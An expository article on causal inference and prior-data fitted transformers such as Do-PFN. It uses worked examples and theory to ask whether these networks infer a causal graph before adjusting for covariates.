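# Do transformers that estimate causal effects in context first find a causal graph and then adjust for covariates?

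## Causal effects, causal graphs and transformers that learn from a table

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies how an outcome would change if someone changed one of its causes, for example whether a drug would raise the recovery rate. A randomised experiment gives the most direct answer. When analysts cannot run one, they use observational data, usually a table with one row per person that records the treatment the person received, the outcome that followed and other characteristics, called covariates. Such a table rarely answers the causal question by itself, because people who take a treatment tend to differ from people who do not.

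Since 2025, several research groups have trained transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) to read a whole table of this sort and estimate the effect in one pass. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) suggested that their network, Do-PFN, may first discover the causal structure behind a table and then make the adjustment that structure requires. This would make sense because the same table can support opposite conclusions under different causal structures.

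### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model (SCM) describes how data are generated. It consists of a causal graph and an equation for each variable. The graph is a diagram without cycles, in which an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out.

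Take an illness with two grades of severity, a drug and a recovery. Let $Z=1$ if the illness is severe, $T=1$ if the patient takes the drug and $Y=1$ if the patient recovers, and draw three independent random numbers $U_Z, U_T, U_Y$ between 0 and 1 for each patient. One possible SCM is

$$Z=\mathbf{1}[U_Z<0.5],\qquad T=\mathbf{1}[U_T<0.2+0.6Z],\qquad Y=\mathbf{1}[U_Y<0.8-0.4Z+0.1T],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Half the patients are severely ill. Doctors give the drug to 80% of them and to 20% of the mild cases. An untreated mild case recovers with probability 0.8; severity takes 0.4 off that figure and the drug adds 0.1.

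Severity in this model is a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. If the drug changed severity and severity then changed recovery, severity would be a *mediator*, a variable through which the treatment acts. A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. Two unrelated causes become related when an analyst looks only at cases with the same value of their collider. For example, suppose a college admits anyone who is good at sport or mathematics, and the two talents are unrelated in the population. Any admitted student who is bad at sport must then be good at mathematics.

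Judea Pearl's do-operator marks the difference between seeing and acting. The expression $P(Y\mid T=1)$ describes recovery among the patients who took the drug. The expression $P(Y\mid do(T=1))$ describes recovery if everybody took it, and in an SCM one computes it by deleting the equation for $T$, writing $T=1$ in its place and leaving the other equations alone. The quantities that the rest of the subject turns on follow from there, and Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, give them in equivalent form:

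- The average treatment effect (ATE) is $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(T=1)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(T=0)]$, the mean change in the outcome if everyone were treated rather than no one.
- The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the same mean change among units with covariate values $x$.
- The conditional interventional distribution (CID) is $P(Y\mid do(T=t),X=x)$, the whole spread of outcomes that such units would have under treatment $t$. Subtracting the mean of the CID for $t=0$ from the mean for $t=1$ gives the CATE.

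An analyst who cannot intervene needs a formula that expresses these quantities through things the table contains. The best-known one is the back-door formula. A back-door path is a path in the graph between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow *into* the treatment, such as $T\leftarrow Z\rightarrow Y$. If a set of covariates $Z$ blocks every back-door path and contains no effects of the treatment, then

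$$P(Y\mid do(T=t))=\sum_z P(Y\mid T=t,Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

This formula, called covariate adjustment, compares treated and untreated units within each level of $Z$, then averages over the levels as they occur in the whole population. Stith and colleagues reach the same formula from assumptions instead of a graph. The main one is *ignorability*, the assumption that, among units with the same covariates, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. They also assume that every kind of unit has some chance of each treatment, and that one unit's treatment doesn't affect other units. They note that ignorability can't be tested in practice.

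The front-door formula covers a case in which the confounder is missing from the table. Suppose the entire effect of $T$ on $Y$ runs through a mediator $M$ that the table does record, and the hidden confounder influences $T$ and $Y$ but not $M$. The analyst can then estimate the effect in two legs. From $T$ to $M$ no confounding interferes; from $M$ to $Y$ there is some, but adjusting for $T$ removes it. Chaining the legs gives

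$$P(Y\mid do(T=t))=\sum_m P(m\mid t)\sum_{t'}P(Y\mid m,t')\,P(t').$$

The mediator makes it possible to estimate the effect correctly here, but putting the same column into the back-door formula would give a wrong estimate. An analyst can't tell from the numbers in a column which use is right.

### One table, two effects

Let the severity model above generate 1,000 patients, and let the counts match the probabilities exactly.

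| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | No drug | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild ($Z=0$) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Severe ($Z=1$) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The raw comparison gives $0.58-0.72=-0.14$, which makes the drug look harmful. The adjusted comparison gives $0.5\times(0.90-0.80)+0.5\times(0.50-0.40)=+0.10$, which makes it look helpful. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Since severity is a confounder in the model that generated these patients, the back-door formula applies and +0.10 is the true ATE. The drug looks harmful in the raw comparison only because doctors gave it mostly to severely ill patients.

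Now change two of the three equations:

$$T=\mathbf{1}[U_T<0.5],\qquad Z=\mathbf{1}[U_Z<0.2+0.6T],\qquad Y=\mathbf{1}[U_Y<0.8-0.4Z+0.1T].$$

Doctors in this world toss a coin. The drug has side effects that push many patients into the severe state, though within either state it improves the odds a little. Severity has become a mediator. This model produces exactly the same table, cell for cell. But if everyone takes the drug, 80% of patients become severe cases and 58% of all patients recover; if no one takes it, 20% become severe cases and 72% recover. The total effect of the drug is −0.14. The figure of +0.10 still has a meaning, namely the effect of the drug with severity held fixed, but no doctor can prescribe that. (A third model fits as well, in which someone records severity at the end and both the drug and the recovery influence it. Severity is then a collider, and the effect is again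 −0.14.)

So a person who adjusts for severity is right if severity is a confounder but recommends a harmful drug if it is a mediator, and there is no way to tell which it is from the table, however many patients it includes. Stith and colleagues call two data-generating processes *observationally equivalent* if they produce the same distribution of observable data. They call an effect *identifiable*, relative to a set of processes considered possible, if any two equivalent processes in the set give it the same value. The confounder and mediator models are equivalent but give different ATEs, so the ATE is not identifiable for anyone who considers both models possible.

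### What can tell two graphs apart

A graph with an arrow between every pair of its three variables is compatible with any table, so the severity data cannot be used to tell which reading is correct, though richer data sometimes can.

One more column may be enough to tell the two graphs apart, such as a gene variant that makes the illness more severe and has no other direct effect. If severity is a confounder, carriers of the variant take the drug more often than other people, because they are more often severely ill and severely ill patients more often get the drug. If severity is a mediator, the coin decides who gets the drug, so carriers and non-carriers take it equally often. Among severe cases alone, the pattern reverses. The gene and the drug are unrelated under the confounder graph but correlated under the mediator graph, because there severity is a collider between them. The correlation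 between gene and drug therefore distinguishes the two graphs, provided that no hidden cause links the gene with the drug and no two influences happen to cancel exactly.

The shape of the noise can also reveal the direction of causation. Suppose $A$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and $B=A+N$, where the noise $N$ is independent of $A$ and also uniform between −1 and 1. The spread of $B$ is the same for every value of $A$, but the spread of $A$ depends on $B$. When $B$ is 0, $A$ can lie anywhere in its range, but when $B$ is close to 2, $A$ must be close to 1. Only the direction from $A$ to $B$ therefore fits the description "a function of the cause plus independent noise". If the cause and the noise are both Gaussian (bell-shaped), a linear relation fits that description equally well in both directions.

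A curved relationship can make the two causal directions distinguishable even when the noise is Gaussian. If $B=A^2+N$ and the noise $N$ is small, each value of $A$ goes with a narrow band of $B$ values. In reverse, $B=1$ goes with two separate clumps of $A$ values, around −1 and +1, and no function of $B$ plus independent noise will reproduce that pattern.

Noise and curvature give clues about the causal graph only if we restrict the form of the equations, for instance by assuming that the noise is additive. For a network trained on simulated data, the simulator determines these assumptions.

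### In-context learning and prior-data fitted networks

Ordinary machine learning fits a new model to each new dataset. *In-context learning* keeps the network's weights fixed and includes the examples in the input. For example, a language model given four English words with their French translations, and then a fifth English word, can often translate the fifth.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, turned this ability into a general statistical method, the prior-data fitted network (PFN). They wrote a program that generates random prediction problems; the distribution of those problems is the *prior*. During training, the program repeatedly draws a problem, generates a dataset from it and hides a label. The transformer then predicts a probability distribution for the hidden label from all the other rows. The loss is the negative logarithm of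 the probability that the transformer assigned to the true value.

This exercise has a known optimum. Write $\psi$ for the process that generated a dataset $D$. The best possible prediction for a new row $x$ is the posterior predictive distribution,

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\psi)\,p(\psi\mid D)\,d\psi,$$

that is, the prediction of each possible process, weighted by how probable the process is given the data. Müller and colleagues proved that their loss equals, up to a constant, the expected divergence of the network's output from this distribution. They also checked the claim on Gaussian processes with fixed settings, a class of models for which one can compute the exact answer, and the network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones.

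The formula contains a posterior over processes, $p(\psi\mid D)$, but training doesn't require the network to compute it. Older methods approximate this posterior and then derive predictions from it, whereas a PFN learns to map the dataset directly to the prediction. We therefore can't tell from good predictions alone how the network produces them.

### How a transformer processes a table

A transformer works on a collection of vectors, one for each piece of the input, or *token*. In an attention step, it computes a score for each pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of information from the other tokens to each token's vector. A small network then transforms each vector separately. These two steps form a layer, and the next layer starts from the resulting vectors. These intermediate vectors are called *activations*, and they carry everything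 the network has computed about a table from one layer to the next.

Do-PFN is tiny compared with a language model. Stith and colleagues count 12 layers and 7.3 million parameters. Its input consists of a context and a query. The context is the observational table, including outcomes, and the query is a row of covariates with a treatment value, for which the user wants the outcome. Every token can attend to the context and none can attend to the query, so the context's activations don't depend on the query. If the network builds a representation of the causal graph from the context alone, it can use the same representation for every query about the table.

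Some of these transformers use one token per row of the table. Others use one token per cell and alternate between attention across the columns of a row and attention across the rows of a column. Published descriptions of Do-PFN suggest different designs. Robertson and colleagues liken its architecture to the 2025 version of TabPFN, a PFN for ordinary prediction that has cell tokens, while Stith and colleagues class it with the first TabPFN, which has row tokens. Anyone looking for a graph inside the network has to check the code to see which design it uses. With cell tokens, a relation between severity and the drug could appear in the attention between their two columns, but with row tokens it could not, because each token already combines all the columns into one vector.

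### How Do-PFN learns to predict interventions

A PFN for ordinary prediction would correctly learn from the severity table that people on the drug recover less often. To estimate causal effects instead, Robertson and colleagues kept the training method but changed what the network must predict. One round of training runs as follows.

1. The simulator draws a random SCM. It picks a graph without cycles, then computes each variable by taking a weighted sum of its direct causes, passing the sum through a square, a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) or a tanh (an S-shaped curve), and adding noise.
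2. It runs the SCM untouched to produce the observational rows that form the context.
3. It draws fresh noise for some new units and records their covariates. It then replaces the treatment equation with a fixed value and recomputes each unit's outcome with the same noise.
4. The network reads the context, the new units' covariates and the treatment that the simulator imposed, and outputs a probability distribution over the outcome.
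5. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the simulated outcome, and a gradient step adjusts the weights.

In the third step, a new unit's covariates keep their values from *before* the intervention, but the simulator recomputes every mediator after the intervention and uses the new values to generate the outcome. In the mediator version of the severity example, a patient recorded as mild may become severe when the simulator imposes the drug. The correct answers, averaged over patients, therefore give the total effect, −0.14. If the simulator had kept severity at its recorded value, they would give +0.10. So training rewards a network for treating mediators and confounders differently wherever it can tell them apart from the data, which the curved equations with added noise often make possible.

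To estimate a CATE, the user queries the same row twice, first with the treatment and then without, and subtracts the second mean prediction from the first. However, *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that during training each simulated unit shows its outcome under only one treatment. The simulator has the causal graph, but the network never receives it, and the loss has no term for identifying it. The network would therefore learn causal structure only if that helped it predict outcomes.

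How much finding a graph helps depends on the prior. *CausalPFN* (Balazadeh Meresht, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) trained a similar network on simulated processes that all satisfy ignorability. The mediator version of the severity model violates that assumption, so for such a network the table has one right answer, +0.10, and adjusting for every covariate is always safe. Do-PFN's prior is not restricted to such processes. It includes confounders, mediators and processes whose effects no amount of data would identify, for which the best output is a wide distribution rather than a confident number. Always adjusting for everything would make Do-PFN less accurate on many of its training tables, so it is the more interesting network in which to look for a graph.

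### Two things called an intervention

The word "intervention" has two meanings in this field, which are easy to confuse because both involve causes. In causal inference, an intervention changes the process that generates the data, as when a hospital gives everyone the drug or a simulator overwrites the equation for $T$. In research on the internals of neural networks, an intervention changes the network's activations. A researcher pauses the computation at some layer, swaps in a vector from a run on another table, lets the computation continue and checks whether the answer changes. This changes the network's computation but not the treatment that any patient in either table received.

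Do-PFN is trained on many interventions on simulated processes and predicts their outcomes. Showing that the network *uses* an internal graph requires intervening on its activations, because a vector may contain information about the graph that later layers ignore.

When Do-PFN estimates a causal effect from a table, does it first represent the causal graph in its activations and use that representation to determine which covariates to adjust for, or does it estimate the effect without this step?

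## The two-step hypothesis, its rivals and what theory says

Robertson and colleagues propose the two-step hypothesis (first discover the structure, then adjust to match) in their paper's discussion, in a paragraph headed "Trust and interpretability". They leave testing it to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithm a network runs, based on its weights and activations. The paragraph appears in the June 2025 version of the paper but not in the discussion section of an expanded version, which adds a consistency proof and further experiments. This difference alone doesn't show that the researchers tested the idea or gave it up.

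The suggestion is imprecise. "Discovering the structure" could mean settling on one graph or assigning probabilities to many, and it could mean recovering every arrow or only those that matter for the effect in question. A network might also estimate effects well without discovering the structure in any of these senses.

### Four candidate procedures

On the most literal reading of the two-step hypothesis, the network picks the most probable graph $\hat G$ and computes the effect $\tau(\hat G,D)$ that this graph implies for the table $D$. Analysts with standard software work the same way. They run a causal discovery algorithm, look at the graph, and apply the back-door or front-door formula.

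Graph averaging would replace the single graph with a weighted sum, $\sum_G p(G\mid D)\,\tau(G,D)$. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery* (Dhir, Ashman and colleagues, 2025) explains that users often need the uncertainty over graphs and not just the best one, because real datasets are finite and several graphs may fit the data equally well. It also points out that the number of possible graphs is very large. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs without cycles, and ten, the most in Do-PFN's original training, allow about $4.2\times10^{18}$. No 12-layer network can score these one at a time, so if Do-PFN averages over graphs, it must use a shortcut. Storing a separate probability for each arrow would lose information. For example, severity confounds the drug's effect only if it influences both the drug and the recovery, and if each of those arrows has probability 0.5, the probability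 that both exist could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

Most of a graph has no bearing on any one effect, so a network could do less computation by finding only a valid adjustment set, meaning a set of covariates that makes the back-door formula correct. If age and severity both influence the drug and the recovery, then reversing an arrow between age and severity changes the graph, but the analyst should adjust for both either way. Ten variables include eight covariates besides the treatment and outcome, and these form only 256 sets. However, a network that looks only for adjustment sets can't apply the front-door formula when the confounder is missing from the table.

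The last candidate maps data to effect with no separable representation of causal structure. A statistician could do something similar by simulating a million tables from Do-PFN's prior and computing a few hundred statistics for each, such as correlations, measures of curvature, and effect estimates with and without each covariate. She would then fit a flexible regression from these statistics to the true effects. For a new table, the regression would return roughly the average effect among simulated tables with similar statistics. It would never compute a graph, but it would still treat confounders and mediators differently whenever the tables containing them had different statistics.

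Even in this last case, the activations would contain information about structure. Suppose two tables have the same raw and adjusted comparisons and differ only in whether a gene variant correlates with taking the drug. A network can't give different answers for the two tables unless that correlation affects its activations somewhere. But the direct mapping lacks a component that determines the adjustment and that a researcher could change without changing anything else, such as the measured strength of the associations.

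The first candidate is the strict form of the two-step hypothesis. In graph averaging, the network still represents structure and then uses it, but it doesn't commit to one graph. In a search for adjustment sets, it represents only the part of the structure needed for adjustment. The direct mapping is the remaining candidate if the hypothesis is false. If the confounder graph has probability 0.7 and the mediator graph 0.3, the candidates differ on the severity table as follows.

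| Procedure | Estimated ATE | If evidence shifts gradually from one graph to the other | What the activations should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one graph, then adjust | +0.10 | The estimate jumps | A nearly all-or-nothing code for the graph; swapping it changes the adjustment |
| Graph averaging | +0.028 | The estimate slides | A graded code for the probabilities of different graphs |
| Find an adjustment set only | +0.10, or +0.028 if it averages over sets | It jumps, or slides if it averages | A code for which covariates to adjust for, unaffected by irrelevant arrows |
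| Direct mapping | About +0.028 if training went well | The estimate slides | Structure mixed up with effect size and other features |

If the data determine the causal graph, the first two procedures and a well-trained direct mapping all give nearly the same answer. An experimenter can therefore tell them apart by their outputs only with tables that fit more than one graph.

The second step is also harder than the word "adjustment" suggests. In the mediator version of the severity model, a patient recorded as mild before the intervention has a 60% chance of becoming severe if the simulator then imposes the drug, given what can be inferred from the record about her noise term. Her probability of recovery under the drug is therefore $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.9=0.66$, compared with 0.50 for a patient recorded as severe. A procedure that only decided not to adjust for severity would predict 0.58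 for both patients, which gets the average effect right but the individual predictions wrong. To predict well in this case, a network must also work out how the treatment would change the covariates in the record.

### What the training loss rewards

Robertson and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 1, that Do-PFN's training procedure minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid do(t),x,\psi)\,\big\|\,q_\theta(y\mid do(t),x,D)\big)\Big].$$

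Here $\psi$ is the SCM that the simulator drew, $p$ is the true distribution of outcomes under the intervention, and $q_\theta$ is the network's output. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|q)$ is the average extra logarithmic loss from predicting $q$ when outcomes follow $p$.

The network receives $D$ and $x$ but not $\psi$, so it must give a single answer for all the SCMs that could have produced the same input. Let $\bar p$ be the average of their interventional distributions, each weighted by the probability of its SCM given $D$ and $x$. The only part of the expected loss that the network can influence is $-\int \bar p(y)\log q(y)\,dy$, which is smallest when $q=\bar p$. Grouping the SCMs by their graphs gives

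$$\bar p(y)=\sum_G p(G\mid D,x)\;p(y\mid do(t),x,D,G).$$

The best possible output is therefore the output of graph averaging, with a further average over equations within each graph.

In the severity example, both readings fit the table equally well, so the data leave the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 where they were. If everyone takes the drug, 70% of patients recover under the confounder reading and 58% under the mediator reading. If no one does, the figures are 60% and 72%. The optimal predictions are

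$$0.7(0.70)+0.3(0.58)=0.664\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7(0.60)+0.3(0.72)=0.636,$$

and the expected ATE is their difference, $0.7(0.10)+0.3(-0.14)=0.028$. Neither graph implies an effect of that size.

The 0.7 in this calculation comes from the simulator. If the simulator drew the two models equally often, the optimal answer for the same thousand patients would be −0.02. The sign changes when the probability of the confounder reading is 7/12, or about 58%.

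Robertson and colleagues make this dependence explicit in the expanded version of their paper, where they split the uncertainty in the optimal prediction into three sources:

$$p(y\mid do(t),x,D)=\iint p(y\mid do(t),x,\psi)\;p(\psi\mid r)\,d\psi\;p(r\mid D)\,dr.$$

Here, $r$ is a class of observationally equivalent SCMs. The first factor describes noise in the outcome, since some patients recover and others don't even when the SCM is known. The second, $p(\psi\mid r)$, describes uncertainty about which SCM in the class is correct, which no amount of observational data can resolve. In this example, the uncertainty is whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. The third describes the uncertainty about the class that remains because the data are finite. For instance, with 100 treated mild patients, the observed recovery rate of 90% has a standard error of three percentage points.

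As the number of rows grows without limit, the third source vanishes and the other two stay. This is the paper's consistency result: the posterior prediction converges to the average over all SCMs equivalent to the true one, and to the truth itself if the true one has no equivalents. (The main text calls these classes "Markov equivalence" classes, a term that usually groups graphs by the conditional independences they imply. The proof uses observational equivalence, which can be a finer division, because curved equations with additive noise may separate graphs that independences alone cannot.)

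Neither result guarantees that Do-PFN's estimates are right for a real hospital. Robertson and colleagues point out that the expectation in Proposition 1 is taken over simulated processes, and that the proposition does not make every causal effect estimable. It would hold even if every simulated dataset had hidden confounding, in which case the optimal network would return wide distributions. The consistency result concerns the exact posterior, which a trained network only approximates. Do-PFN trained for two days on one graphics card, using tables of 10 to 2,200 rows. The network is slightly underconfident about identifiable effects, and Robertson and colleagues list an imperfectly minimised loss as one possible reason.

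With yes-or-no outcomes, the network would lose little by choosing one graph instead of averaging. Predicting 0.70 and 0.60 in place of 0.664 and 0.636 adds about 0.003 nats of loss per query (a nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). With continuous outcomes, it can lose a great deal. Suppose two graphs predict outcomes that lie 0.2 apart, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average in the synthetic case studies on which Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN. A network that chooses the likelier graph then loses $0.2^2/(2\times0.05^2)=8$ nats each time it is wrong, or 2.4 on average if it is wrong 30% of the time. Averaging loses at most 0.61. The network could reduce its loss by widening its prediction, but the best prediction is a distribution with two peaks, one for each graph. Do-PFN can output such a distribution because it divides the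 range of outcomes into bins and assigns a probability to each. Its regression training therefore strongly favors hedging between graphs.

### Using the same rows twice

Statisticians have a separate reason to distrust the strict two-step procedure. If an analyst picks the graph and estimates the effect from the same data, the errors in the two steps are related, and the usual confidence intervals don't account for this.

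Suppose a drug has no effect. A discovery algorithm draws an arrow from drug to recovery only if the estimated effect is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance in 5% of samples. The analyst reports an effect only when the arrow is there. In those samples the ordinary 95% confidence interval always excludes zero, which is the true effect, so none of the reported intervals contains the truth.

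*Valid Inference after Causal Discovery* (Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for causal discovery algorithms. It finds that naive confidence intervals miss the true effect much more often than their nominal error rate, and it develops corrected intervals. A simpler fix is to use half the rows to find the graph and the other half to estimate the effect, though each step then has less data.

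An exact Bayesian average needs no such correction when the data come from its prior, because it keeps the graphs that a discovery algorithm would discard. Its 90% intervals then contain the true outcome for 90% of queries. This coverage is an average over simulated datasets and isn't guaranteed for any particular one. A network that chose one graph and treated it as certain would be overconfident on ambiguous tables. Good calibration on such tables would therefore be evidence against that procedure, but it wouldn't distinguish graph averaging from a direct mapping, because both should be calibrated after good training.

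### Why an optimal answer does not reveal the procedure

One can reach 0.028 by computing an effect for each graph and taking a weighted average, or by starting from the raw comparison, −0.14, and adding 70% of the 0.24 gap between the raw and adjusted comparisons. The statistician with her million simulated tables would get the same number without a formula for either graph. Proposition 1 determines the best output for each table but doesn't constrain the steps used to compute it.

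Robertson and colleagues write $do(t)$ inside the network's output $q_\theta$, where it marks what the network approximates. They add in a footnote that this output is formally not the result of applying the do-calculus (Pearl's rules for rewriting interventional quantities in terms of observational ones) to an observational distribution.

A model that outputs a causal graph alongside its effect estimate may not have used the graph to compute the estimate. *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (Zhu, Mansoldo et al.) presents TabPFN-CFM, which predicts both causal structure and outcomes from observational data. The two predictions could draw on the same features without the outcome prediction depending on the predicted structure.

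The procedures may give different estimates on tables unlike those in training. A network with a reusable representation of the graph might still estimate effects accurately when a familiar graph appears with an unfamiliar combination of equations. There is less reason to expect this of a regression on summary statistics. I would not rely heavily on this argument.

since a discovery step can also fail on unfamiliar equations, and the outputs alone would not show which step had gone wrong.

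### Where the prior makes structure worth finding

CausalPFN is poorly suited to testing for an internal graph. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues trained it only on processes that satisfy ignorability, so it can always adjust for every covariate. Whether the network chooses a graph, averages over graphs or searches for a valid adjustment set, it can therefore use the same adjustment, and these candidates become equivalent.

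Knowing the causal structure could still improve precision. Adjusting for a covariate that influences the treatment but has no connection with the outcome removes no bias and makes the estimate noisier, so a network would gain a little by giving that covariate less weight. But it can use something like regression to find which covariates help predict the outcome, without working out the direction of any arrow. If researchers looked for a graph in CausalPFN and found none, that would therefore be weak evidence about Do-PFN, whose prior includes both confounders and mediators.

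### What transformers can provably do

It remains to ask whether a transformer could carry out the proposed steps at all. For the first step, the closest result comes from Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*. Their data are sequences of $H$ tokens. Each token after the first has exactly one parent among the earlier tokens, and a table of transition probabilities $\pi$ determines how it depends on that parent. The input contains $L$ example sequences with the same hidden parents, and the network must predict the tokens of one more. Since every earlier token is equally likely to be the parent beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

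$$P(\text{parent of }h\text{ is }h'\mid\text{examples})=\frac{\exp\sum_{l}\log\pi(x^l_h\mid x^l_{h'})}{\sum_{h''<h}\exp\sum_{l}\log\pi(x^l_h\mid x^l_{h''})}.$$

For example, suppose there are two symbols and a token copies its parent with probability 0.8. In three example sequences, the third token matches the first token every time and the second token once. The likelihood is $0.8^3=0.512$ if the first token is the parent and $0.8\times0.2^2=0.032$ if the second is. The posterior probability that the first token is the parent is $0.512/0.544$, or 94%.

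Wei and colleagues show that two attention layers can compute this. In the first layer, each of $L$ heads (attention computations that run in parallel) fetches the token at the same position from a different example, so the vector at position $h$ holds that position's tokens from all the examples. The second layer compares these vectors, giving the pair $(h,h')$ the score $\sum_l x_{h'}^{l\top}Wx_h^l$. If the weight matrix $W$ equals $\log\pi$, this score is the exponent in the formula above. Attention then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, as Bayes' rule requires. The attention weights equal the posterior over parents in the limit where each first-layer head puts all its attention on one token. The proof covers the network's final prediction only in the limit of many examples, where it matches the true distribution.

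Wei and colleagues then trained networks on the task and compared the learned matrix with $\pi$. For this comparison, they held part of the network at its constructed values. In a network with 20 symbols, the error was 0.028 when the matrix was normalised by columns and 0.35 when it was normalised by rows. The column comparison is the appropriate one because adding a constant to any column of $W$ leaves the attention weights unchanged. Standard transformers, with the usual feed-forward layers, developed the same attention patterns and chose parents about as accurately as the Bayesian formula.

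This is good evidence that training can produce averaging over structures inside a transformer, and that researchers can read it off the weights. But the task is much easier than Do-PFN's. The order of the tokens settles the direction of every arrow. The transition probabilities never change, so the network can store them in its weights and needs to infer only the parents. Each token's parent can also be inferred separately, so although ten tokens allow 362,880 parent structures, the network needs to score only 45 pairs. In Do-PFN's tables, the columns are not in causal order, the equations are new each time, and the arrows can't be inferred separately because the graph can't contain cycles.

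Wei and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions on the transition probabilities, enough examples always reveal the true parent. Do-PFN's prior does not guarantee this. In Wei and colleagues' task, "causal structure" means which earlier token the next one depends on, and there is no intervention or confounder to adjust for.

Their construction does not fully carry over to continuous data, which make up most of Do-PFN's input. If each token is a vector equal to a rotated and shrunken copy of its parent plus Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood of a candidate parent includes its squared length, $\|x_{h'}\|^2$. The second layer's score multiplies one vector by another and has no such term. Wei and colleagues prove that no choice of $W$ in this simplified design reproduces the Bayesian weights for all data. Their trained networks came close to the Bayesian benchmark with about 20 examples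 but fell short of it with few. Do-PFN has more layers, and its feed-forward networks can compute squares, so the limit does not directly apply to it.

An older method uses attention for the second step, covariate adjustment. *Towards Causal Foundation Model* (Zhang, Jennings and colleagues, 2023) introduced CInA, which uses attention to compute covariate-balancing weights. These weights make the treated and untreated groups resemble each other in their covariates. In the severity table, counting each treated mild patient 5 times and each treated severe patient 1.25 times gives the treated group the same mix of mild and severe cases as the whole population. Its weighted recovery rate is then $(5\times90+1.25\times200)/1000=0.70$, the same as the back-door formula gives. An attention layer is well suited to this form of adjustment because it computes weighted averages. CInA assumes that the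 covariates it is given are the right ones to balance.

Liang, Balasubramanian and Lai (2024), in *Transformers Handle Endogeneity in In-Context Linear Regression*, study a case where a hidden confounder rules out ordinary adjustment but the table includes an *instrument*, a variable that influences the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. The standard method, two-stage least squares, first predicts the treatment from the instrument and then regresses the outcome on that prediction. Liang et al. show that a transformer can imitate a gradient-based procedure that converges to the same solution. Here too the columns' roles are given, so the network doesn't have to discover which one is the instrument.

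Constructions exist for inferring a simple structure and for estimating an effect when the structure is given, but none of these three infers the role of each column and then uses that role to select the formula. That link is the part of the hypothesis that matters most for Do-PFN.

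## Tests that compare the models' estimates with known effects

If Do-PFN infers the role of each covariate and adjusts accordingly, its estimates should be accurate whether a covariate is a confounder or a mediator. Simulated data allow a direct check, because the simulator can run the same SCM with and without the intervention. Robertson and colleagues ran this check on six small graphs, with 100 datasets for each.

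### Six graphs with known answers

| Case study | Structure | Are the recorded covariates enough to remove confounding? |
|---|---|---|
| Observed confounder | One covariate influences both treatment and outcome | Yes |
| Back-door | A hidden cause of the outcome influences the treatment only through a recorded covariate | Yes |
| Observed mediator | The treatment is random and acts partly through a covariate | No, adjusting for the mediator removes part of the effect |
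| Confounder and mediator | One covariate of each kind | No, for the same reason |
| Front-door | A hidden confounder, with the whole effect running through a recorded mediator | No, but the front-door formula works |
| Unobserved confounder | A hidden common cause of treatment and outcome | No, and the effect is not identifiable |

Each dataset has its own random weights, curves and noise levels. Anyone repeating the experiment should start from the released datasets rather than the paper's table of equations, because the table prints the same equations for the back-door and front-door cases, and the treatment has no effect on any variable in them.

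The error measure is the squared difference between the predicted and true values, divided by the squared range of the true values and averaged over units. A score of 0.01 therefore corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the range. Robertson and colleagues show these scores in box plots and test whether the ranking of the methods is statistically significant, but they print no table of values, so most of their results are rankings.

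Do-PFN predicted outcomes under intervention with significantly lower error than a random forest, TabPFN, and a control network called Dont-PFN. It also estimated the CATE and the ATE significantly better than a range of standard effect estimators, including causal forests, double machine learning, and two neural networks built for the purpose. These estimators all assume that the recorded covariates are enough to remove confounding, so Robertson and colleagues split the CATE results by whether that assumption holds. Almost every method did worse on the four graphs where it fails, and Do-PFN had the lowest error in both groups.

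### What each comparison isolates

Dont-PFN has the same prior as Do-PFN but learns to predict outcomes in the unaltered SCM, so comparing the two shows what the interventional training target adds.

For two of the six graphs, however, the two targets are the same. When the covariates $X$ meet the conditions for the back-door formula,

$$P(Y\mid do(T=t),X=x)=P(Y\mid T=t,X=x).$$

When severity is a confounder in the severity example, an ordinary regression on drug and severity predicts a 50% chance of recovery for a treated severe patient, which is also the correct interventional answer. With enough data on every combination of drug and severity, Dont-PFN could get this right without any causal knowledge.

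Robertson and colleagues attribute Do-PFN's advantage over regression partly to a mismatch between the context and the queries. Most severely ill patients in the severity table took the drug. In the queries, the simulator assigns the drug without regard to severity, so many queries concern untreated severe patients, of whom the table has few. Do-PFN, unlike Dont-PFN, trains on such mismatched queries. An extra case study, "Common Effect", supports this explanation. In it, the treatment and the covariate are unrelated and both influence the outcome, as in a randomised trial, so the mismatch disappears and ordinary regression predicts about as well as Do-PFN. Do-PFN may therefore beat regression on the observed-confounder graph because it extrapolates better, so that result is little evidence of how the network chooses an adjustment.

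The mediator graphs are a better test because a network must handle a mediator differently from a confounder to do well on them. In the mediator version of the severity example, a regression that holds severity at its recorded value predicts a 90% chance of recovery for a treated patient recorded as mild. The correct figure is 66%, because the drug may make her case severe.

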